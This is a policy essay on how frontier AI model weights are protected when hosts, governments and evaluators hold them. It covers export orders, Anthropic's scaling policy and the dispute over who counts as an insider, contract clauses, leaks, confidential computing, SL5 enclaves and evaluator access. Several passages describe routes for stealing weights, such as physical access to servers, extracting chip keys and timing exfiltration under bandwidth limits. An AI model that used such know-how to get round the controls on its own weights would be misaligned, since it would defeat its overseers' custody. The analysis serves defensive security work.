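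On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters quoted him. None of the reported conditions specifically covers where the weights are stored or how well a host protects them.

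Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. It maintains that the technique had revealed nothing special, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran this test itself, in its own defence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had described the flaw as making a cyber weapon usable and said that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. If Anthropic's test is right, the order kept very little from foreigners, who could have got the same code from models that remained on sale.

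Four members of the House questioned the process in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether he had followed the statute's procedure for controlling emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

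A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which may leave the court little to decide. The department can therefore still use the power, which remains untested in court, and a developer planning to send weights abroad could receive a similar letter.

An export licence requirement also does nothing about weights that a developer has already published, as Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Rozenshtein notes that strict controls on weights would restrict foreign researchers inside AI companies, some of whom might be needed to fix a dangerous model.

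### The government as recipient

The government also receives models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models for threats to national security. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards.

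Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. A thief would want them for the same reason, so they need better protection than the public version. The newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, but The Decoder reports no security terms for that testing. It does not specify whether CAISI receives a copy of the weights or only access, who would be responsible if a copy leaked, or when CAISI must delete its copy.

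These details would decide whether the developer could watch the tests and end CAISI's access on its own, or would need the government's help to do both, as at Los Alamos. Anthropic has promised government testers some of its computing capacity and staff to work beside them. That would allow at least some testing without a transfer of custody, though Anthropic does not rule out a transfer.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a broader, voluntary arrangement in which developers would let the government examine certain models before releasing them and before giving any other partner access. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, so outsiders cannot tell which ones do. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out the AI Office's powers to demand access. RUSI adds that developers are nevertheless reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a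 regulator.

The same worry now applies in Washington, because CAISI belongs to the department that shut down Fable 5. A developer that shows CAISI a flaw might reasonably fear another order. A developer is also poorly placed to question the government's security. It could decline to join a voluntary scheme, but RUSI argues that the June order showed how easily the government can make voluntary cooperation compulsory. A laboratory risks much less by refusing to ship plague to a recipient it doubts.

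Negotiations over the details took place largely in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as ad hoc. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The unknowns Conner lists include which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

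The last of these could affect safety directly. If the framework stopped a US developer from sending a model to a competent foreign testing institute, fewer people could look for the model's faults. If it allowed the transfer but set no security requirements, the developer would have to judge the institute's security for itself. There are legitimate reasons to keep a threshold for dangerous capabilities secret, since an attacker could use it to work out which models are worth stealing. Those reasons are much weaker for a rule that, say, a testing laboratory must delete its copy within 30 days.

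### Does anyone license the recipient?

None of these laws requires the recipient of model weights to be registered and its premises inspected before the weights arrive, as the select agent rules do for plague. The EU and California regulate the developer. Officials can use export licensing to decide whether a foreign recipient may have the weights, and could attach security conditions to a licence, but there is no general licence requirement for weights now that the 2025 rule is gone. A host in the same country as the developer can take custody of the weights without any official checking its security first.

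Inspectors could visit the data centres that host model weights much as they visit BSL-3 laboratories, because weights sit on particular machines in particular buildings. The most capable models also have far fewer hosts than users. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a model offered as a cloud service has no physical inventory, storage facility or site to visit, and that its users register with little more than an email address. This is a good argument against treating each user like a laboratory that orders anthrax, but not against inspecting the hosts that have custody of the weights.

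The value of licensing hosts would depend on what inspectors checked. Registration would have exposed the invented laboratory that ordered plague from ATCC in 1995, but it did not reveal the live spores at Dugway. An invented host is already unlikely for model weights, since developers know the large cloud companies they deal with. It is harder to find out whether a genuine host is careless, and current laws leave the developer to do that with whatever rights it can negotiate.

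## What contracts and company policies require of those who receive weights

No law requires a host to guard a developer's weights well, so a developer that wants good protection has to get the host to agree to it. Most hosting contracts are confidential, but developers publish their own safety policies, which contain a few promises about weights that other companies hold.

### Anthropic's promise about partners

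Anthropic made the most explicit promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and expected the work to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under the standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

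The standard's "Third-party environments" clause required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even if a model ran in a partner's environment with "a different set of safeguards". The criteria included access controls, monitoring and audits with independent testing. A copy of the weights in an Amazon data centre had to meet the same criteria as a copy on Anthropic's own systems.

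The clause only required a document, and Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decided whether it was good enough. They then shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if they could not show that the safeguards met the standard. The clause did not require Anthropic to publish its evidence about a particular host.

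Anthropic (2026) also keeps a non-binding October 2024 list of planned safeguards on its policy page. The list includes temporary access to weights with a second employee's approval, fake weights to bait intruders, and regular audits of cloud environments. The audits were meant to catch misconfiguration, such as a storage folder left open, and would probably not catch a dishonest technician at the cloud company.

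### Habryka's argument

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to host Anthropic's models, as Amazon and Google already did. The same day Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) there. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.)

Habryka's first premise is that weights are at most as secure as the computers that hold them. Claude was sold in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, so he inferred that copies of its weights sat in many ordinary data centres. His second premise comes from Anthropic's list of the attackers it meant to withstand under ASL-3, which included criminal hackers, terrorists and "corporate espionage teams".

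He then imagined a senior executive at one of the hosts ordering such a team to take the weights. The team could get as much physical access as it wanted by altering an entry log or redirecting a job to a different machine. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. If he was right, Anthropic was not protected against a kind of attacker it had promised to withstand, and was probably breaking its own policy.

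The claim that hosts employ espionage teams at all sounds like the least plausible step. Habryka put the chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of the theft at about 50%. He put the chance that any of them would consider it worth attempting within the next year at about 6%. A critic replied that the theft would be a serious crime that would send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

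Habryka's argument can hold even if the hosts are unlikely to attempt an attack, because Anthropic promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try. Anthropic did exclude about ten groups with the resources of a state and the skill to develop new kinds of attack. Habryka doubted that this exclusion covered the hosts, since a team with physical access would not need a new kind of attack.

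### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the revision of 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern.

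Before that revision, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it promised to withstand. The revision changed a footnote to exclude every sophisticated insider, defined as an insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. If an executive at a host is an insider in this sense, the promise does not cover theft by that executive.

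Clinton answers that Anthropic's protections also apply at the hosts, and that Anthropic never promised to stop this particular attack. These answers are compatible, but they offer different kinds of reassurance.

The wording of the policy partly supports both readings. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests that insiders are its own staff. But the definition depends on access to systems, which a technician at Amazon may well have. Habryka reported that none of the several other people he had asked thought it reasonable to call a data centre company's employees insiders. He estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. He also pointed out that, on the broad reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive, with a polite request not to use them, and still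 keep its promise.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic at first defended the broad reading of "insider", noting that the US government's cybersecurity agency also seems to use the word for people outside a company's own staff. He later explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. Under that definition, a host's employee who can reach the machines but is not authorised to access the weights would still be an attacker that Anthropic had promised to withstand. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

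If the broad reading of "insider" is right, Anthropic's promise does not cover the hosts' staff, and that settles the dispute. Under Karnofsky's narrower reading, the promise covers most of them, so the dispute depends on whether one of them could get the weights out.

Dave Kasten, another participant in the discussion, focused on that factual point. He argued that customers often rely on hosts they cannot fully check, and that they reduce the risk with compensating controls, which make up for a missing safeguard. These include guards, staff vetting and encryption keys that the system supplies only when needed. The big cloud companies also hold top-secret data for the US government, so they presumably know how to deal with disloyal staff. Kasten said that Habryka had not identified an attack that would get past all these measures. He thought the risk would fall substantially if Anthropic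 put real effort into verifying Amazon's precautions against insiders.

Habryka replied that the top-secret clouds are special facilities and that Claude's weights were in ordinary ones. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic itself described the hardware protections needed against a host with physical access, most of which were not yet standard in data centres.

Kasten had a fair point, because Habryka was guessing about machines he had never seen. However, Anthropic had promised to document how its weights would be safe at its partners' sites. Such a document would largely settle the argument, but Anthropic has not published one. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether Anthropic broke its promise. Habryka has the better reading of the text, but he did not show that a host's staff could extract the weights.

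Habryka complained that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised. He did not think its choice was especially reckless, and he was not even sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### What replaced the promise

Karnofsky said during the argument that he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point. He then led the development of version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the third-party clause or the list of attackers. The clause is also absent from the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic's summaries of the versions in between list no change concerning partners.

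Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and to describe them in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it departs from the practices in a report, it must either correct the departure or track and report the change. The officer responsible for the policy must review whether major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it.

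In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments about future ones. They may be right about the safeguards, but outsiders have lost a standard they could hold Anthropic to. The old version required a Google data centre to meet the ASL-3 criteria, and outsiders could ask whether it did. Now the officer has to judge whether a hosting contract is consistent with a policy whose main text has no specific rule for hosts.

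The Risk Reports might fill this gap, but Anthropic may remove information from the public version to comply with contracts with third parties. A host can therefore use a contract to keep its security arrangements out of the public version. Anthropic must disclose that it has removed something and tries to give a brief reason.

The new policy also describes the likely thieves differently. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends protection against individuals and "relatively small teams". Karnofsky had similarly said that, at that level of capability, he worried most about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

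For more capable models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 on RAND's scale, but it does not commit to doing so alone. For models that can automate AI research, its policy adds that companies under a credible shared safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". No such regime exists yet. Google and Microsoft both host Anthropic's models and develop their own, so the policy implies that, for now, a developer of models this capable should treat such hosts as possible threats to its weights.

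Breaking Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically break California's SB 53, because Anthropic uses separate documents to meet its legal obligations. According to Williams and Freund, one of these is called the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other large developers have been less specific about partners. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists security measures for highly capable models, such as restricted access and independent audits. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels on RAND's scale. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to restrict access to any model it judged too risky to release and to protect that model from theft.

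These are mostly promises about what the developer itself will do. None of the 2025 editions appears to have an equivalent of Anthropic's old clause. A general promise to protect the weights arguably covers every copy, wherever it is, as the EU's Article 55 seems to. But a company accused of neglecting a partner's copy could more easily answer that it never promised anything about partners.

The omission matters more for OpenAI, which has long relied on Microsoft's data centres, than for Google, which runs its models largely in its own.

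### Terms a provider can put in a contract

A safety policy can bind only the company that adopts it, so a provider needs a contract to bind a recipient. Several types of contract term are useful.

A flow-down clause requires the recipient to meet duties the provider already has and to pass them on to its own subcontractors. The US military has long used one for cybersecurity, which requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a set security standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and put the same terms in relevant subcontracts. An AI developer could similarly make its host promise the "adequate" protection that the EU requires of the developer. If the host failed, the developer could claim damages or end the contract, but the EU couldn't fine the host for breaking Article 55, because the clause creates a duty only to the developer.

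An audit clause lets the provider, or a firm it appoints, inspect the recipient. Of these terms, it is the best for finding hazards that the recipient has not noticed or would prefer to hide, but its usefulness depends on what the auditor may see. Large cloud companies usually give customers a standard report from an outside auditor instead of letting each customer inspect their sites. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could see the cameras, or reliable entry records, at every site with its weights. An auditor who visits one data centre also learns little about the locks at another. If the recipient refuses an inspection, the provider at least has a clear breach to act on, rather than only a suspicion of bad security.

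A notice clause obliges the recipient to report problems. Such clauses usually cover incidents, so a provider that also wants to hear about hazards has to write them in, for example by naming failed audits, shared passwords and unrepaired software flaws. The recipient can report only what it knows, and a careless recipient may know very little. In the Mythos Preview case, strangers reportedly used credentials belonging to someone at an evaluation contractor. If the contractor was unaware of this, even a strict notice clause would not have warned Anthropic. The provider can sue over a late report, but it may struggle to prove when the recipient found out. (The test failures of 2026 later led to proposals for stricter terms.)

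A deletion clause requires the recipient to destroy its copies when the contract ends or when the provider asks. It should cover backups and altered versions as well as the original file. Under the uniform agreement for biological material, a recipient may get up to a year to finish its research, but a contract for weights could allow a few days, because deleting the file doesn't interrupt an experiment by the host. The recipient usually signs a certificate of deletion. If the certificate is false, the provider has good grounds to sue, but the signature does not prove that the file is gone, just as Dugway's death certificates did not prove that its anthrax spores were dead.

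Limits on onward transfer forbid the recipient to give the weights to anyone else without the provider's consent. The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement has the same rule for biological samples. A court can order a recipient who breaks the rule to stop sharing the weights or to pay damages. But the rule does not bind someone who downloads a leaked copy without having signed the agreement. Against that person, the provider would have to rely on copyright or trade secret law. Copyright normally protects works by human authors, and it is unclear whether that includes numbers produced by a training process. Trade secret protection is also hard to defend once the weights are on thousands of computers.

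These terms do little to help the provider if enforcing them would do it too much harm. A developer that serves millions of customers from one company's computers cannot move them in a week, even if that company has plainly broken the contract. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, which probably makes a lawsuit between them less likely. Cloud contracts also commonly cap what the host must pay, and a developer can normally recover only its own losses, not those of people whom a thief harms with the model.

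### OpenAI's terms with the Department of War

A provider can also keep its own staff and safeguards at the recipient's end, so it depends less on what the recipient reports. OpenAI took this approach in an agreement it announced at the end of February 2026 with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. According to OpenAI, the department may use the models only through a cloud service, OpenAI runs the safety systems, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI also said it would not supply versions without safety training or install its models on machines in the field.

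The agreement also restricts use. OpenAI named mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons among the things it would not support.

This gives OpenAI more control than it seems to have at Los Alamos. OpenAI operates the filters, so it can adjust them and has some chance of noticing misuse. Its cleared staff may also notice poor security before anyone files a report, though secrecy rules could limit what they tell their colleagues.

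The operator of the classified cloud has custody of the weights. OpenAI's published terms mainly cover what the department may do with the models, and include little about how the operator must protect the weights. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the department broke it. But it might hesitate to do so while the armed forces were relying on the model, and the government can pressure a company that does.

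### What evaluators must do

Evaluators are usually much smaller than cloud companies, and a developer can refuse them more easily. The developer can demand good security from them, but it can also use security as an excuse to keep critics out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which RUSI published with Google's support, tries to address both problems. It draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations.

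Hurel and colleagues start from how much of the model an evaluator can see. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights. They then rate how serious various risks are for six types of access. The risks include theft of the model, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the evaluation ends. An evaluator that can only query the model cannot leak weights it does not have, so it would make little sense to require the same precautions from it as from one that holds the weights.

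The framework assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both, and some of the safeguards are contractual. Its principles include giving evaluators no more access than they need, ending that access on time and assuming that someone will break in. These principles are sensible. The Mythos Preview case, a month before the framework's publication, had shown why credentials deserve attention. But the framework is a proposal, and an evaluator has to follow it only if a contract requires it. It also leaves out government regulators and models that anyone can download, so CAISI's tests seem to fall outside it.

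The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency, so that readers can trust the result. These conditions mostly protect evaluators from pressure by the developer. AEF-1 is not a standard for keeping weights secure, so a developer could not rely on it to show that an evaluator's computers were safe.

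### Two leaks

Recipients have leaked weights despite the terms they accepted. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It reviewed applications individually and gave approved researchers the weights under a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove.

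Meta sent takedown requests to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, but these requests did nothing about the copies already in circulation. Meta had a licence agreement with every approved researcher and could in principle have sued the leaker, but nobody has publicly identified that person. Proving who was responsible would have been difficult because so many recipients had the same files. Meta continued to give researchers access, and that July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

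Mistral, a French AI company, did better at finding the source of its leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2 and said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was quantised, with its numbers rounded so that it would run on smaller computers, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show where a copy came from.

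Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, which must have made the source of the leak easier to find, whether or not the watermark helped. Once it knew which customer was responsible, Mistral could have ended the contract or claimed damages, but it has not said publicly whether it did either. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file and instead suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader might credit Mistral. He could be relaxed because the model was old. If the customer had leaked Mistral's newest model, a successful lawsuit might have brought in some money but could not have undone the leak.

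## Technical ways to keep control of weights on another party's computers

A developer can encrypt its weights before sending them to a host and keep the key. The host can then store the file, back it up or even lose it without exposing the model. But a processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and anyone with full control of an ordinary computer can copy them from its memory while the model is running.

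Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that other software on the machine cannot read, including the operating system and the host's administrative tools. The provider still has to confirm remotely that its key will end up in such an area. Remote attestation helps by giving the provider cryptographic evidence from the computer about which hardware and software it is running.

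### From an encrypted file to a running model

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for protecting AI models in this way. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OPAQUE aimed it at developers whose customers insist on running a model on computers they control. Until then, confidential computing for AI had mainly protected the customer's data. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said the new standard "protects the model from the customer".

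The provider encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it may decrypt them. The host copies the encrypted file to its server and starts a program in the protected area. This program contacts a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key, and requests a single-use random value called a challenge.

The processor then measures the program by computing a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the code. It signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the challenge and a transport key that the program will use to receive secrets. If the provider's conditions require it, the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for an AI model, must also produce signed evidence.

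The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip's manufacturer through valid, unrevoked certificates, and that the statement answers the new challenge rather than replaying an old answer. If anything fails to meet the conditions, the broker sends no key. Otherwise, it encrypts the decryption key so that only the requesting program can open it, and that program decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

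This would make deletion much easier to enforce. If the provider withdraws its permission, the broker refuses the next request for the key, and any encrypted backups the host has kept become useless. A program that is already running still has the key, however, so the provider would also need to limit how long it can run before it must request the key again.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The publicly downloadable demonstration proves much less because, as Pogorelec points out, it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing all 91 tests shows that the software follows its own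 rules. To learn whether a host's machines are secure, a developer has to run a separate test on those machines.

### What the provider still has to trust

The exchange depends on the chip's signing key staying inside the chip. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is protected, and the broker cannot tell from the signature that the statement is false. Researchers with physical access to confidential computing hardware have broken it. OPAQUE refers its users to that research and does not claim to have solved the problem.

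Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force of security specialists, that chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A threat model lists the attackers that a product should withstand, so these models leave out a host's technicians, who can open the server. The dispute over whether hosts count as insiders was largely about such people. Confidential computing is therefore least useful against the attacker Habryka imagined, and most useful against a remote intruder or an administrator who has only a login.

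The provider must also trust the program it has approved. If that program has a flaw that leaks weights, the processor will still attest to it. Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler danger, in which an attacker extracts the weights by combining several individually authorised operations. They report that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They also note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the isolation of the GPU's memory depends on protections in the computer's main processor, so breaking those protections can expose the GPU's memory. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes that dependence, but hardware features of this kind take years to reach products.

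Software alone offers even less control. *TaylorMLP*, a prominent scheme, publishes a transformed version of the weights that still gives correct answers but runs up to eight times slower. Its designers hoped that nobody could recover the original weights from it, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, which gives much stronger guarantees, but their methods are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, too slow for a large commercial model.

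Better hardware is therefore the more promising approach, and experts seem to agree. When *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank areas of work by importance, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The ranking also suggests that they considered neither problem solved.

### Controls for the whole building

Attestation covers a chip and its software, but a thief might instead bribe a guard or plant a faulty component. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercriminals and insiders, covering 31 comparatively feasible methods of attack. RAND adapted the controls from a US government catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, and designed them so that an organisation could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

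A provider can therefore list SL3's 262 controls in a contract, and an auditor can check each one. If the contract only required "SL3 security", the parties could disagree about what that means at a cloud company. Organisations with high security needs often follow the NIST catalogue already. However, SL3 isn't meant to stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, separate "weight enclaves" contain the machines that work directly with the weights. Only tested and signed code may run in these enclaves, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times in the secured areas around the machines.

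Each enclave has a physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth, the amount of data that can leave each second. The task force wants this limit to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

The draft suits a developer's own research better than commercial hosting. Its main example is a company that uses its models to automate AI research. A model in a network without outside connections cannot answer the public's questions. Los Alamos, where the machine is already disconnected from the internet, could follow the draft more easily than an Amazon data centre could.

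Under the draft, an organisation's own chief security officer or site manager would approve its facilities, whereas a plague laboratory has to satisfy government inspectors. The provider would therefore rely on the host's own assessment of its building, unless the contract gave someone else the right to inspect it. The task force is also unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough without the government's help. It aims to have such security available in 2028 or 2029.

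### What a bandwidth limit buys

An example with invented figures shows how a limit works. Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and that a thief has taken over a machine inside the enclave. The time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the speed of the link:

| Speed of the outgoing link (invented) | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours |
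| 1 megabit per second | 8 million seconds, or about 93 days |

A theft that takes 2.2 hours can be finished within one night shift. If it takes 93 days, staff have a reasonable chance of noticing the strange traffic, and if they cut the link halfway, the thief has only half the file, which is unlikely to work as a model. A cautious thief who used only a tenth of the link's capacity would need two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

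The limit gives the defender time but does not detect theft, so if nobody watches the link, the thief finishes on day 93. A quantised copy, like the one of Mistral's model that leaked in 2024, might be a quarter of the size and take only 23 days. A thief with access to ten sites holding the same full-size model could take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. The limit also does not stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

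Limiting bandwidth also restricts honest traffic, which is a serious problem for hosts. If each token of an answer takes four bytes and each user receives 30 tokens a second, a link of 1 megabit per second can serve about 1,000 people at once. Serving a million people at once from one site would take about 1 gigabit per second, and a thief could again copy the weights in 2.2 hours. The host could divide its users among many sites with slower links, but thieves would then have more sites to break into.

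Even a very slow link lets the model's answers out, because it is there to carry them. A competitor could still collect those answers for distillation, and an intruder could use the model for a cyberattack without copying its weights.

### Keeping the weights and admitting the evaluator

Unlike a cloud host, an evaluator can often work without custody of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

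- AL1 combines black-box access (questions and answers only) with minimal information about the model. It might be enough for a small update.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information. It might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- AL3 offers white-box access, including fine-tuning, and comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' findings.

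A developer can give evaluators deeper access while keeping the weights on its own machines, by letting them use some white-box tools through a programming interface. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that shut off automatically and records of what each evaluator did. Evaluators who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token may still be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. A version that never refuses requests could also help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack.

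METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under an arrangement of this kind. OpenAI let METR use the final model and a version METR calls "railfree" through an interface. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This access was generous by industry standards, but it still counts as black-box on Charnock and colleagues' scale because METR did not see the model's internals. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

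A developer that keeps its weights on its own computers avoids the risk of another party losing control of them, but evaluators with little access may miss a dangerous capability. They may also get too little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Reviewers on the developer's premises

The developer can reduce that conflict by having the evaluators work on its premises. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received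 a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed.

In November OpenAI extended the approach to four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, and the research laboratories Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive materials including source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reviewers on site could therefore in principle study a model more closely than METR could through an interface in June, without taking custody of anything.

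The terms differ among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI supplies the devices, approves each team member and decides any requests for further access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, but not its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

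OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics consider these terms far weaker. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for security or intellectual property reasons, and that it chooses which staff Apollo's team can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

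Some of these restrictions protect the weights much better than others. A reviewer cannot lose a laptop in transit if it never leaves the building. A list of employees whom reviewers may speak to does little to prevent theft of the weights, although it may protect other secrets, which AI companies worry reviewers could carry to rivals. The list also makes it harder to find out what OpenAI's staff are worried about. A developer that refuses to transfer a model for security reasons therefore has a good case for requiring the locked laptop, but a much weaker one for choosing which employees reviewers may speak to.

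### Does the provider still have to check the recipient?

Technical controls replace some of the checks on a recipient. Attestation lets a provider verify which software is running instead of trusting the host's account. The broker repeats this check whenever a program requests the key, far more often than inspectors visited Dugway. A host's weak passwords also matter less if a stolen login gives an intruder only an encrypted file, but a stolen login that allows use of the model is as dangerous as before.

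Since the known weakness is physical access, the provider needs to know who can open the servers, who repairs them, and what happens to a faulty processor when the host replaces it. It also needs to know how many sites can decrypt the weights. A chip's signed statement doesn't include this information, so the provider still needs an inspection or an auditor it trusts.

These arrangements reduce the harm a careless host can do, because it is unlikely to extract a key from a processor by accident, but a dishonest host with skilled engineers might do so on purpose. The provider therefore has somewhat less need to check the host's competence and more need to check its honesty and motives, which are harder to inspect. A host that builds its own models, such as Google or Microsoft, has more to gain from a rival's weights than one that does not.

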